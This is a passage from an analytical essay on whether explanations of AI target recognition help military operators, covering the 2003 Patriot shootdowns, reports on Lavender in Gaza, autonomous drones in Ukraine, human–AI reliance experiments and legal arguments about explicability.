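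Software can correct the figure if someone enters the base rate, but in a war that rate is usually an estimate, and the true rate may change when a column of refugees takes the same road. Improving the recogniser also helps less than one might expect. For 90 per cent of the flags on this road to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles, a fiftyfold improvement.

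### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot's computers classify what its radar detects. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen.

One of the aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery also sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply.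 The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British board listed eight contributory factors. The programmed criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

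The American investigation placed more responsibility on the aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the jet's failed IFF equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot misclassified as a ballistic missile. Hawley, whose team examined both cases for the Army, reports that earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training never covered it. The Army instead taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles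 for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had atrophied. Hawley diagnoses automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do.

The war was also an extreme case of a low base rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to only about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the whole war.

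Patriot compared flight profiles with criteria that people had written, so opacity was not the problem here. Its screen could have shown the reason for the Tornado's symbol, perhaps as "descending towards you, no IFF reply". That might have reminded the crew that a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would look the same. But they also needed to know that allied aircraft were returning to a base nearby, and they were more likely to learn that through a better link to headquarters.

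Both the Defense Science Board and Hawley recommended giving operators more control. This adds risk in heavy missile attacks, which the largely automatic design is meant to handle, because people may be too slow. A crew that waits to see whether an apparent missile changes course is in danger if the object is a missile.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that Israeli forces in Gaza had used software called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Their report relied on anonymous intelligence officers. UPI (2024) cites a Guardian report that Lavender had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets.

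According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said that people normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the marked person was male. They did this knowing that the system erred in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynetnews, which draws on the Guardian, that figure came from a random sample in which an intelligence unit found Lavender 90 per cent accurate, and the military then approved its extensive use.

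If officers had checked all 37,000 people at this speed, the work would have taken about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. At an error rate of 10 per cent, Lavender would have marked 3,700 people wrongly, and checking each person's sex would not have caught any of the men among them. This assumes that the 10 per cent refers to the people Lavender marked. If it refers to everyone the software assessed, most of whom were presumably not fighters, the share of marked people who were marked wrongly could be much higher, as with the vehicles on the road.

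The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and added, "This is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The reply gives no review time or error rate.

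The reply concerns the rules, while the officers described what they did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds them at least partly compatible and argues that the main issue is how thoroughly people vetted targets after the software's initial analysis. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

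The Patriot crew had one minute because they believed a missile was on its way. If the officers' account is right, the 20 seconds in Gaza had no such physical cause. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said commanders were always pressing for more targets. In +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, experts also attributed the killing in Gaza to concerted human decisions. A faithful explanation of each mark would have made little difference under a policy that neither left time to read it nor required anyone to.

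### Few operators for many weapons

Newer weapons may leave operators even less time per decision. RBC-Ukraine's 2026 news report *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* describes ALITA, an air-defence system that the company Aero Center was developing against Russian attack drones. It was to have 64 interceptor drones on 16 launch platforms. The interceptors would take off automatically when the system detected a threat and fly towards it at up to 450 kilometres per hour. Two people would run the system, and an operator would give the final command to destroy each target.

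If a large raid required all 64 commands within one minute, each of the two operators would have less than two seconds per interceptor, and an interceptor could fly more than 200 metres in that time. The operators would probably have to approve targets in groups. They would still give the final command, but could hardly examine the reasons for any single classification.

### Slow and jammed links

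An explanation can influence an attack only if the whole exchange between weapon and person fits into the time before impact:

$$t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{read and decide}} + t_{\text{reply}} < t_{\text{impact}}$$

Suppose a drone identifies a truck 600 metres away and flies towards it at 30 metres per second, so that it will hit in 20 seconds. The drone's small computer needs 5 seconds to produce a heat map, the radio sends the map in 3 seconds, the operator takes 10 seconds to study it and decide, and an order to abort takes 1 second to arrive. The order therefore arrives after 19 seconds, one second before impact. If interference slows the map's transmission to 13 seconds, the order arrives 9 seconds after impact.

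A slow link also affects what engineers choose to send. An image of 128 by 128 pixels, with one byte per pixel, is about 131,000 bits and takes 13 seconds to send at 10,000 bits per second. A label, a score and a position fit into about 160 bits and arrive almost at once. So when the link is poor, the operator is likely to get the recogniser's conclusion without the image needed to check it. The information is also out of date when it arrives. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle moves 28 metres during a two-second delay, which may bring it alongside a different vehicle.

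Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to put target recognition on the drone itself. A common compromise is for a person to choose the target while the link works and for the drone to finish the approach alone. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian officer quoted by RBC-Ukraine, says that current drones can lock on to a target and follow it over the last metres, and that a person gives the final command to strike. If the link fails during the approach, a person has already seen and chosen the target. The drone can still lose track of it and follow something else, but it does not have to choose a target from everything on the road.

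### Drones that fly without a link

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that drones without human oversight had killed soldiers in battle for the first time. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms the date of the report and that the test took place two years earlier. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who supplied the technology and now heads Aero Center.

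*Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (Crooks and Liars, 2026) quotes a description of a single test with ten quadcopters. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front line in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Kokhanovskyy said that "there is no connection to the drone at all" and that nobody could see its video. This, and RBC-Ukraine's statement that the drones flew in radio silence, suggest that they operated without a link by design. An opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire describes them instead as cut off from their communications link, which could suggest jamming.

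There is little evidence about the attack. RBC-Ukraine reports that it was not recorded, and that piloted reconnaissance drones later found a destroyed truck and the bodies of several soldiers. Pictures taken afterwards can show what the attacking drones hit, but not what else they detected or why they chose these targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukraine's government prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy says that his country never used the technology more widely.

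A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 left more evidence. Homeland Security News Wire reports that its wreckage contained cameras and a computer chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that the object-recognition software was unencrypted and that investigators could read it. The software may show what kinds of object the drone was looking for, but if the recogniser was a neural network, the code would not show why it responded as it did to the camera images that day.

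### Why judgement has to come before launch

A drone without a radio link could still calculate a faithful explanation and store it. Investigators might read it later if the memory survived the explosion. But nobody could read it before impact or stop the attack if they disagreed with it, and neither a better explanation method nor a clearer screen would change this. Designers can program a drone to turn back when it loses contact, but this too is a choice people make before launch.

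Puscas describes interfaces as a backup that lets operators intervene when events "invalidate planning assumptions". Without that backup, the assumptions have to hold for the whole flight. Kokhanovskyy said the people who launched the drones in the test knew that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". They had to judge whether anyone other than enemy soldiers, including civilians and their own troops, could be in the area when the drones arrived.

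That judgement becomes less reliable as the flight gets longer. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 8 kilometres in ten minutes, so it could be outside the area at launch and inside it when the search begins. A trench line that civilians left months ago may stay free of them for ten minutes, but nobody can assume that a road in daily use will.

Explanations can still inform this decision if engineers obtain them early enough. If tests show that the recogniser relies on muddy ground to identify trucks, the commander can learn this before launch and keep the drone away from farm tracks.

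## Experiments on whether explanations improve human decisions

Even an operator with a working link and plenty of time may gain nothing from an explanation, because people can accept both a wrong label and the reasons given for it. Researchers test this by giving people machine advice, some of it wrong, and comparing how many errors they catch with and without an explanation. Most participants have been civilians doing harmless tasks, though a few experiments have used simulated air strikes or military cadets.

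### Appropriate reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance on a machine's advice as accepting the advice when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, the usual result of automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Psychologists call underreliance algorithm aversion when the person has good evidence that the machine is reliable.

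Experimenters need to count both kinds of error, because a person can avoid either one completely by always accepting the advice or always rejecting it. If $p$ is the share of advice that is correct, $a$ the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and $c$ the share of wrong advice that the person corrects, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose an explanation makes a recogniser's labels more convincing, so that operators accept 97 per cent of correct labels instead of 95 ($a$) but catch only 45 per cent of wrong ones instead of 55 ($c$). If 84 per cent of the labels are correct, the operators' accuracy hardly changes, rising from 88.6 to 88.7 per cent. On the road in the earlier example, where only 15 per cent of the flags were correct, the same changes in $a$ and $c$ would lower accuracy from 61 to 53 per cent. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore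 miss a drop in the share of errors people catch, and that drop matters more where wrong advice is common.

### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a weakness in many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations help. In these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. With an AI that good, anything that persuades people to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

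Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that LIME rated as influential or phrases that one of the researchers picked. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

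On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 89 per cent when people saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. But when the AI was right, people who saw an explanation did better than those who saw only its answer and confidence, and when it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and the logic questions.

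On the book reviews, the explanations raised accuracy by about 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so participants learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because the software told them after every answer whether they had been right. An operator whose target is 30 kilometres away may not find out for days, if at all, whether a decision was right.

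The phrases that the researcher picked worked no better than LIME's. The researcher chose phrases that supported each answer without knowing how the model had reached it, so this result concerns how convincing explanations are rather than how faithful they are to the model's reasoning. It suggests that making an explanation more sensible to readers will not, on its own, help them catch errors.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so doubting it more could lead people to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw this design with the researcher's phrases still called the AI's help useful, compared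 with 57 per cent of those who saw only a confidence figure. If an army asked its operators whether they found explanations useful, they could likewise say yes about a display that did not help them.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to change how and when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions and push people to think. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise that ingredient. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful person could notice that one was missing.

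Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Another group worked without AI.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
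| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People corrected more than three times as large a share of the AI's errors when the design forced them to think, but people without an AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the forcing designs also made people reject more correct suggestions. Judging from the averages, about 67 per cent of people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient when the AI was right, compared with about 72 per cent of those who saw the explanation at once.

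The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that making people decide first works better than the other two. The warning about uncertainty also made no significant difference. Everyone who had the AI also got its explanation, so the results show the effect of interrupting people but not the effect of the explanation.

People handled wrong suggestions worst when they trusted and liked the system most. Forcing also helped some participants more than others. Among those who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

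### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues disagree with the view that people are bound to rely too much on machines. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

$$q \times b > k$$

where $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $b$ the benefit of catching an error, and $k$ the effort of checking. On this view, explanations failed in earlier experiments because they did not lower $k$ enough. If an AI answers a question about a passage of text and adds a written justification, checking the justification can take about as much effort as answering the question unaided.

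In five experiments testing this, 731 people tried to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because checking the explanation there took less work than solving the maze alone. Overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers earned higher pay. In the last experiment, people put a higher money value on explanations when the mazes were hard and when the explanations were easy to understand.

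Mazes suit explanations unusually well because a person can confirm a proposed route by tracing it to the exit. A heat map doesn't let an operator confirm the model's answer in this way. Even if it faithfully shows that the wheels raised the truck score, the operator still has to look at the vehicle and judge whether it is a truck, just as they would without the map. Other information could make checking easier, such as a second picture from a lower angle or the date of the intelligence record behind a recommendation. Neither describes how the model reached its answer, although a faithful explanation might point the operator to the record.

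### Whether people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of more than 100 experiments in a meta-analysis. They compared each combination of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse, with a Hedges' $g$ of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Combining the two improved performance when people alone were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was better.

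*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work using AI agents that find new experiments, read them and extract the results with little human involvement. Its estimate is −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The two intervals overlap, so the lower estimate does not show that people have become worse at working with AI. Mistakes by the agents could also have affected the estimate.

These averages cover many kinds of AI assistance and do not isolate the effect of explanations. The comparison is also demanding, since a combination can beat the person alone and still fall short of the AI, as with the fake reviews. The more useful result for weapons is that combinations gain when people are better than the AI at the task. In a landscape unlike those it was trained on, a recogniser may be much worse than a person at telling trucks from buses, and an operator with a clear picture could then correct many of its errors.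 But the operator does not know in advance which images the recogniser will get wrong, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that a convincing explanation of a wrong label could make the error harder to spot.

### Random advice on simulated strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied how far people follow a machine's advice on whether to kill. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again, then chose whether to launch a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them it could be wrong.

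In the laboratory, 135 participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their initial accuracy of 72 per cent fell to 54 per cent in those cases. In an online version with 423 people, participants changed 67 per cent of their answers after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. They changed their answers slightly more often with a talking humanoid (68 per cent) than with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box (65 per cent), so removing human features from the interface would have prevented few of these changes.

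Participants followed the robot even though it had given them no evidence of competence. They had some reason to listen to it, because they rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, they never learned whether an answer was correct, and those online thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Holbrook and colleagues propose cognitive forcing as a remedy, but their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

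One possible reason is that the symbol had disappeared from the screen, so they could only check what the robot said against an uncertain memory. In the meal experiment, the photograph stayed available and showed the missing ingredient. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that this was the reason, but it fits the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues about the effort of checking.

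People can also keep making a biased AI's errors after they stop using it. In one of the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images first with a biased AI and then without it. They still made the AI's kind of error when working alone, and the number of errors did not fall as they continued. They showed the same bias on ambiguous images, which suggests that they had learned it as a rule. If operators learn in the same way, switching off a faulty recogniser may not immediately restore their own judgement.

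### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

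People changed their answers in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice, counting those in which the adviser agreed with them. Among people advised by an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

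Changing an answer is not always a mistake, so these figures measure influence more than automation bias. Another result comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased. This is a correlation, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways.

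### Experiments with military cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, and civilians in 9 per cent. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

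The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. For cadets, it covers 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the machine.

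Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The description had little effect on the comparable civilians. Considering a system's test history is sensible and requires no explanation of how the system reaches its answers. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the adviser's actual accuracy, so following it did not help the cadets.

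Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the difference between the groups, but they did not test this. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, before chatbots were common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, about half changed their answers, whether the assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). When the assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so the experiment cannot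 show whether the cadets relied too much on the advice. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, many followed two contradictory recommendations within one session, which gives some reason to doubt that human approval is an independent check.

### From these tasks to an operator's screen

Neither experiment with cadets compared advice with and without an explanation, so the evidence about explanations comes from civilians, who risked a small bonus at most. Higher pay made people check more in the maze experiments, so operators who know that a mistake could kill someone might also check more carefully. But combat adds fatigue and time pressure, which make checking harder, and people in the aircraft experiment relied more on advice when the task was harder.

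The machines in these experiments also made many more mistakes than a good recogniser makes in tests. Between 16 and 50 per cent of their advice was wrong, so participants had many chances to notice errors. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the explanation of the next one.

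Forcing people to think is the design feature in these experiments with the clearest benefit against wrong advice, but it also leads them to reject more correct advice and takes time. A 30-second wait would have used half of the minute that the Patriot crew had in 2003. The delay would be more practical in work like the target vetting reported from Gaza, where no incoming missile limited the time to decide. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made a difficult answer easy to verify, but few explanations of image recognisers do this. Highlighting the evidence for an answer was not significantly better than showing a confidence figure, whether software or a person had selected the evidence.

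An army could test whether its explanations help by repeating Bansal and colleagues' comparison using trained operators and its own recogniser. It would need to include known errors at about the rate it expects in the field, and count separately how many errors the operators catch and how much correct advice they reject.

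## Whether lawful and accountable force requires an explanation

The law might require explanations even though they seldom help operators catch errors. A commander could need one before an attack to judge whether to launch it, and an investigator could need one afterwards to establish who should be held responsible for it. The main treaties on the conduct of attacks contain no rule about explaining software. People who think the law requires explanations infer this from the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

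### From the rules on attack to a duty to understand

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Before an attack, a person must judge whether the target is lawful and how much harm to civilians to expect.
- If the weapon selects the target, the person can make this judgement only by anticipating what the weapon will do.
- People can anticipate a weapon if it has a track record in similar conditions, or if they understand what it responds to.
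- War takes weapons into conditions in which nobody has tested them.
- So the people who use such a weapon must understand it.

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, defends most of these steps. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that users who do not understand a system well enough cannot predict what it will do, and so cannot make sound legal judgements about using it. Article 36 wants a treaty to prohibit such systems.

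The organisation Article 36 wants "explicability". According to its *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, this means that people can make sense of a technology's inner workings, which helps to make someone accountable for its use. The idea comes from civilian law and policy on automated decisions. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, compares it to European data-protection law, which he reads as giving people a right to a meaningful explanation of automated decisions about them.

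Moyes asks that users be able to describe, before launch, the external conditions that will make the weapon apply force. He does not expect soldiers to read code. He and his colleagues recorded their discussion on an online platform that they could use even though none of them fully understood it. For the radar-hunting munition, the description is a list of frequencies. For a weapon whose recogniser was trained on pictures of tanks, users may only be able to say that it attacks things that look like tanks, in a sense nobody can specify. Moyes thinks target profiles like this might be unacceptable, and that profiles that change after launch clearly are.

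Under Article 36, a state therefore needs a general description of the weapon before use, which a heat map of one image does not provide. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That standard also concerns the weapon's effects and does not require a reason for every label.

### How far a person has to judge each target

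The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses its main rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which supports the premise that people must make the judgement. But this does not mean they must examine every object separately. An artillery officer who shells an occupied trench judges the trench as a whole and never sees most of the soldiers in it. A commander with good evidence that only military vehicles use a certain road at night can also judge an attack on any vehicle there. It then makes little legal difference which truck a drone picks or why.

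The commander's judgement depends much more on the weapon if civilians share the road. If one vehicle in ten is a bus, the expected harm depends on how often the recogniser mistakes buses for trucks, so the commander needs an estimate of that error rate. An explanation might help with that estimate, but tests on buses could provide it more directly.

### What it means to anticipate a weapon

Holland Michel considers every autonomous system somewhat unpredictable, and gives the example of a drone that maps tunnels. However reliable the drone is, nobody knows what it will meet inside, so nobody knows exactly what it will do. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple program with one fixed output for every input. Wood thinks users need to be able to predict what the system will do in a given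 situation, for example that the drone will turn back if it meets water.

Such a prediction is useful only if the user can recognise the situation it describes. A network with fixed weights gives essentially the same output whenever it receives the same image, so anyone who knew every pixel in advance could predict the output. The commander knows about trucks, buses, roads and weather rather than pixels, and may see no important difference between a bus on tarmac and a bus on mud. If the recogniser labels them differently, the rule "it attacks trucks and ignores buses" will fail in a way the commander had no reason to expect.

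Someone therefore has to discover that the mud matters and tell the commander in usable terms. Designers might find this out from heat maps, experiments like Shaya's, or the weapon's mistakes on a test range. Article 36's requirement allows all three methods, although Moyes doubts that learned target profiles can meet it.

### Whether a good record is enough

Wood holds that soldiers who know when a weapon works and when it does not can use it lawfully without knowing why. Weapons training already teaches this, and nobody expects soldiers to be designers or repairmen as well. The argument is convincing for a weapon like the Phalanx gun, which responds to a few well-known triggers.

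Wood extends the point to some opaque systems. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run under a US defence research programme, AI pilots outperformed human pilots in several areas of close air combat. The AI pilots were almost certainly opaque in some respects, but Wood sees little risk of targeting mistakes in combat between fighter jets. The risk is low only once someone has established that the other aircraft is hostile. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot crews shot down in 2003 were friendly military jets flying over a war zone.

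As with the snow-covered vehicles in the earlier example, a high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in some conditions. Suppose engineers test a recogniser on 900 vehicles in open country and 100 in towns. It correctly labels 891 of the vehicles in open country and 60 of those in towns. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, but an army that uses it in a town will get an accuracy of 60 per cent.

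To avoid this mistake, the army has to know that the difference between town and country matters. It could also sort the test results by season, vehicle colour or time of day, but some of these may make no difference. The army can't tell which differences between the test range and the battlefield matter without some understanding of what the recogniser responds to. It therefore needs some understanding of the system to know where the track record applies, although the argument treats the two as alternatives.

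The premise that war departs from tested conditions is true of many uses but not all. A navy, for example, can use its warship recogniser only in the open sea and clear weather in which it was tested. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but does not justify a blanket conclusion about them. However, such restrictions exclude many of the places where an army would most like to use the weapon, and an enemy can deliberately change the conditions.

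The argument therefore supports requiring that someone responsible for the attack know enough about what triggers the weapon to tell where its record applies, and keep it out of places where the record does not apply. Meeting this requirement does not take a reason from the weapon for each label, or a person who can read its weights.

### Explanations for designers rather than soldiers

Wood thinks explanations are useful mainly to the people who design weapons and investigate their faults. When a weapon operates without supervision, explanations "hold zero value during deployments" because nobody is there to read them. Wood doubts that explanations prepared before launch would help either. Viewing angle, temperature and light can all affect how a weapon labels an object, so a complete list of relevant factors would be too long to use, and a short one would omit combinations the weapon might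 encounter.

For supervised weapons, Wood worries that explanations could do harm. A short explanation can mislead. In an example from Rudin, a model is given a picture of a dog, and its heat map for "Siberian husky" looks much like its heat map for "transverse flute". Soldiers might have to train as computer scientists to understand an explanation detailed enough to reveal such a problem. Wood also fears that armies would cut training, assuming that anyone who has used one explainable system can operate another, and would treat explainability as a "check box" for permissible use.

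Wood has no measurements to support these fears, but the fears fit the results of a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers on two of three tasks.

The objection to explanations given before launch is weaker, because an incomplete warning can still be useful. The earlier warning about muddy ground and farm tracks leaves out most of what affects the recogniser, but it could prevent an attack on a tractor. Such a warning starts as an explanation for designers and reaches the commander as a restriction on use, so soldiers can depend on an explanation they never see.

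Wood's main historical case is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the computerised Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork between the crew, the system and other units, and argues that making Aegis explainable would not have addressed them. Like the Patriot cases, the case shows that an explanation is not sufficient for safe use. It is weaker evidence on whether an explanation is necessary when a trained network makes the classifications, since Wood acknowledges that nothing in Aegis was likely to be opaque in principle.

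### The comparison with soldiers and dogs

Armies already rely on people and dogs whose reasoning nobody can fully examine. Wood points out that people cannot fully explain their own judgements, and that the handler of a combat assault dog has no access to the dog's reasons but learns when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about what motivates dogs in general and still be worse at predicting what this dog will do.

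Wood illustrates this with Buddy, the family's Labrador, who has at least six ways of sniffing. One of them, faster and more frantic than his normal sniffing, means he has noticed food and is trying to reach it before anyone stops him. That description does not help a stranger who has never seen him sniff normally.

The comparison with human soldiers shows that lawful warfare has never depended on knowing exactly how those who fight reach their decisions. It helps less in deciding how much to trust a recogniser, because people and recognisers make different kinds of mistakes. A tired soldier may mistake a bus for a truck in bad light, and his commander can foresee this because he has been tired himself. But nothing in the commander's own experience would lead him to expect a recogniser to label a plastic turtle a rifle. Unlike a recogniser, a soldier can also answer to a court for what he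 did, even if he describes his reasons inaccurately.

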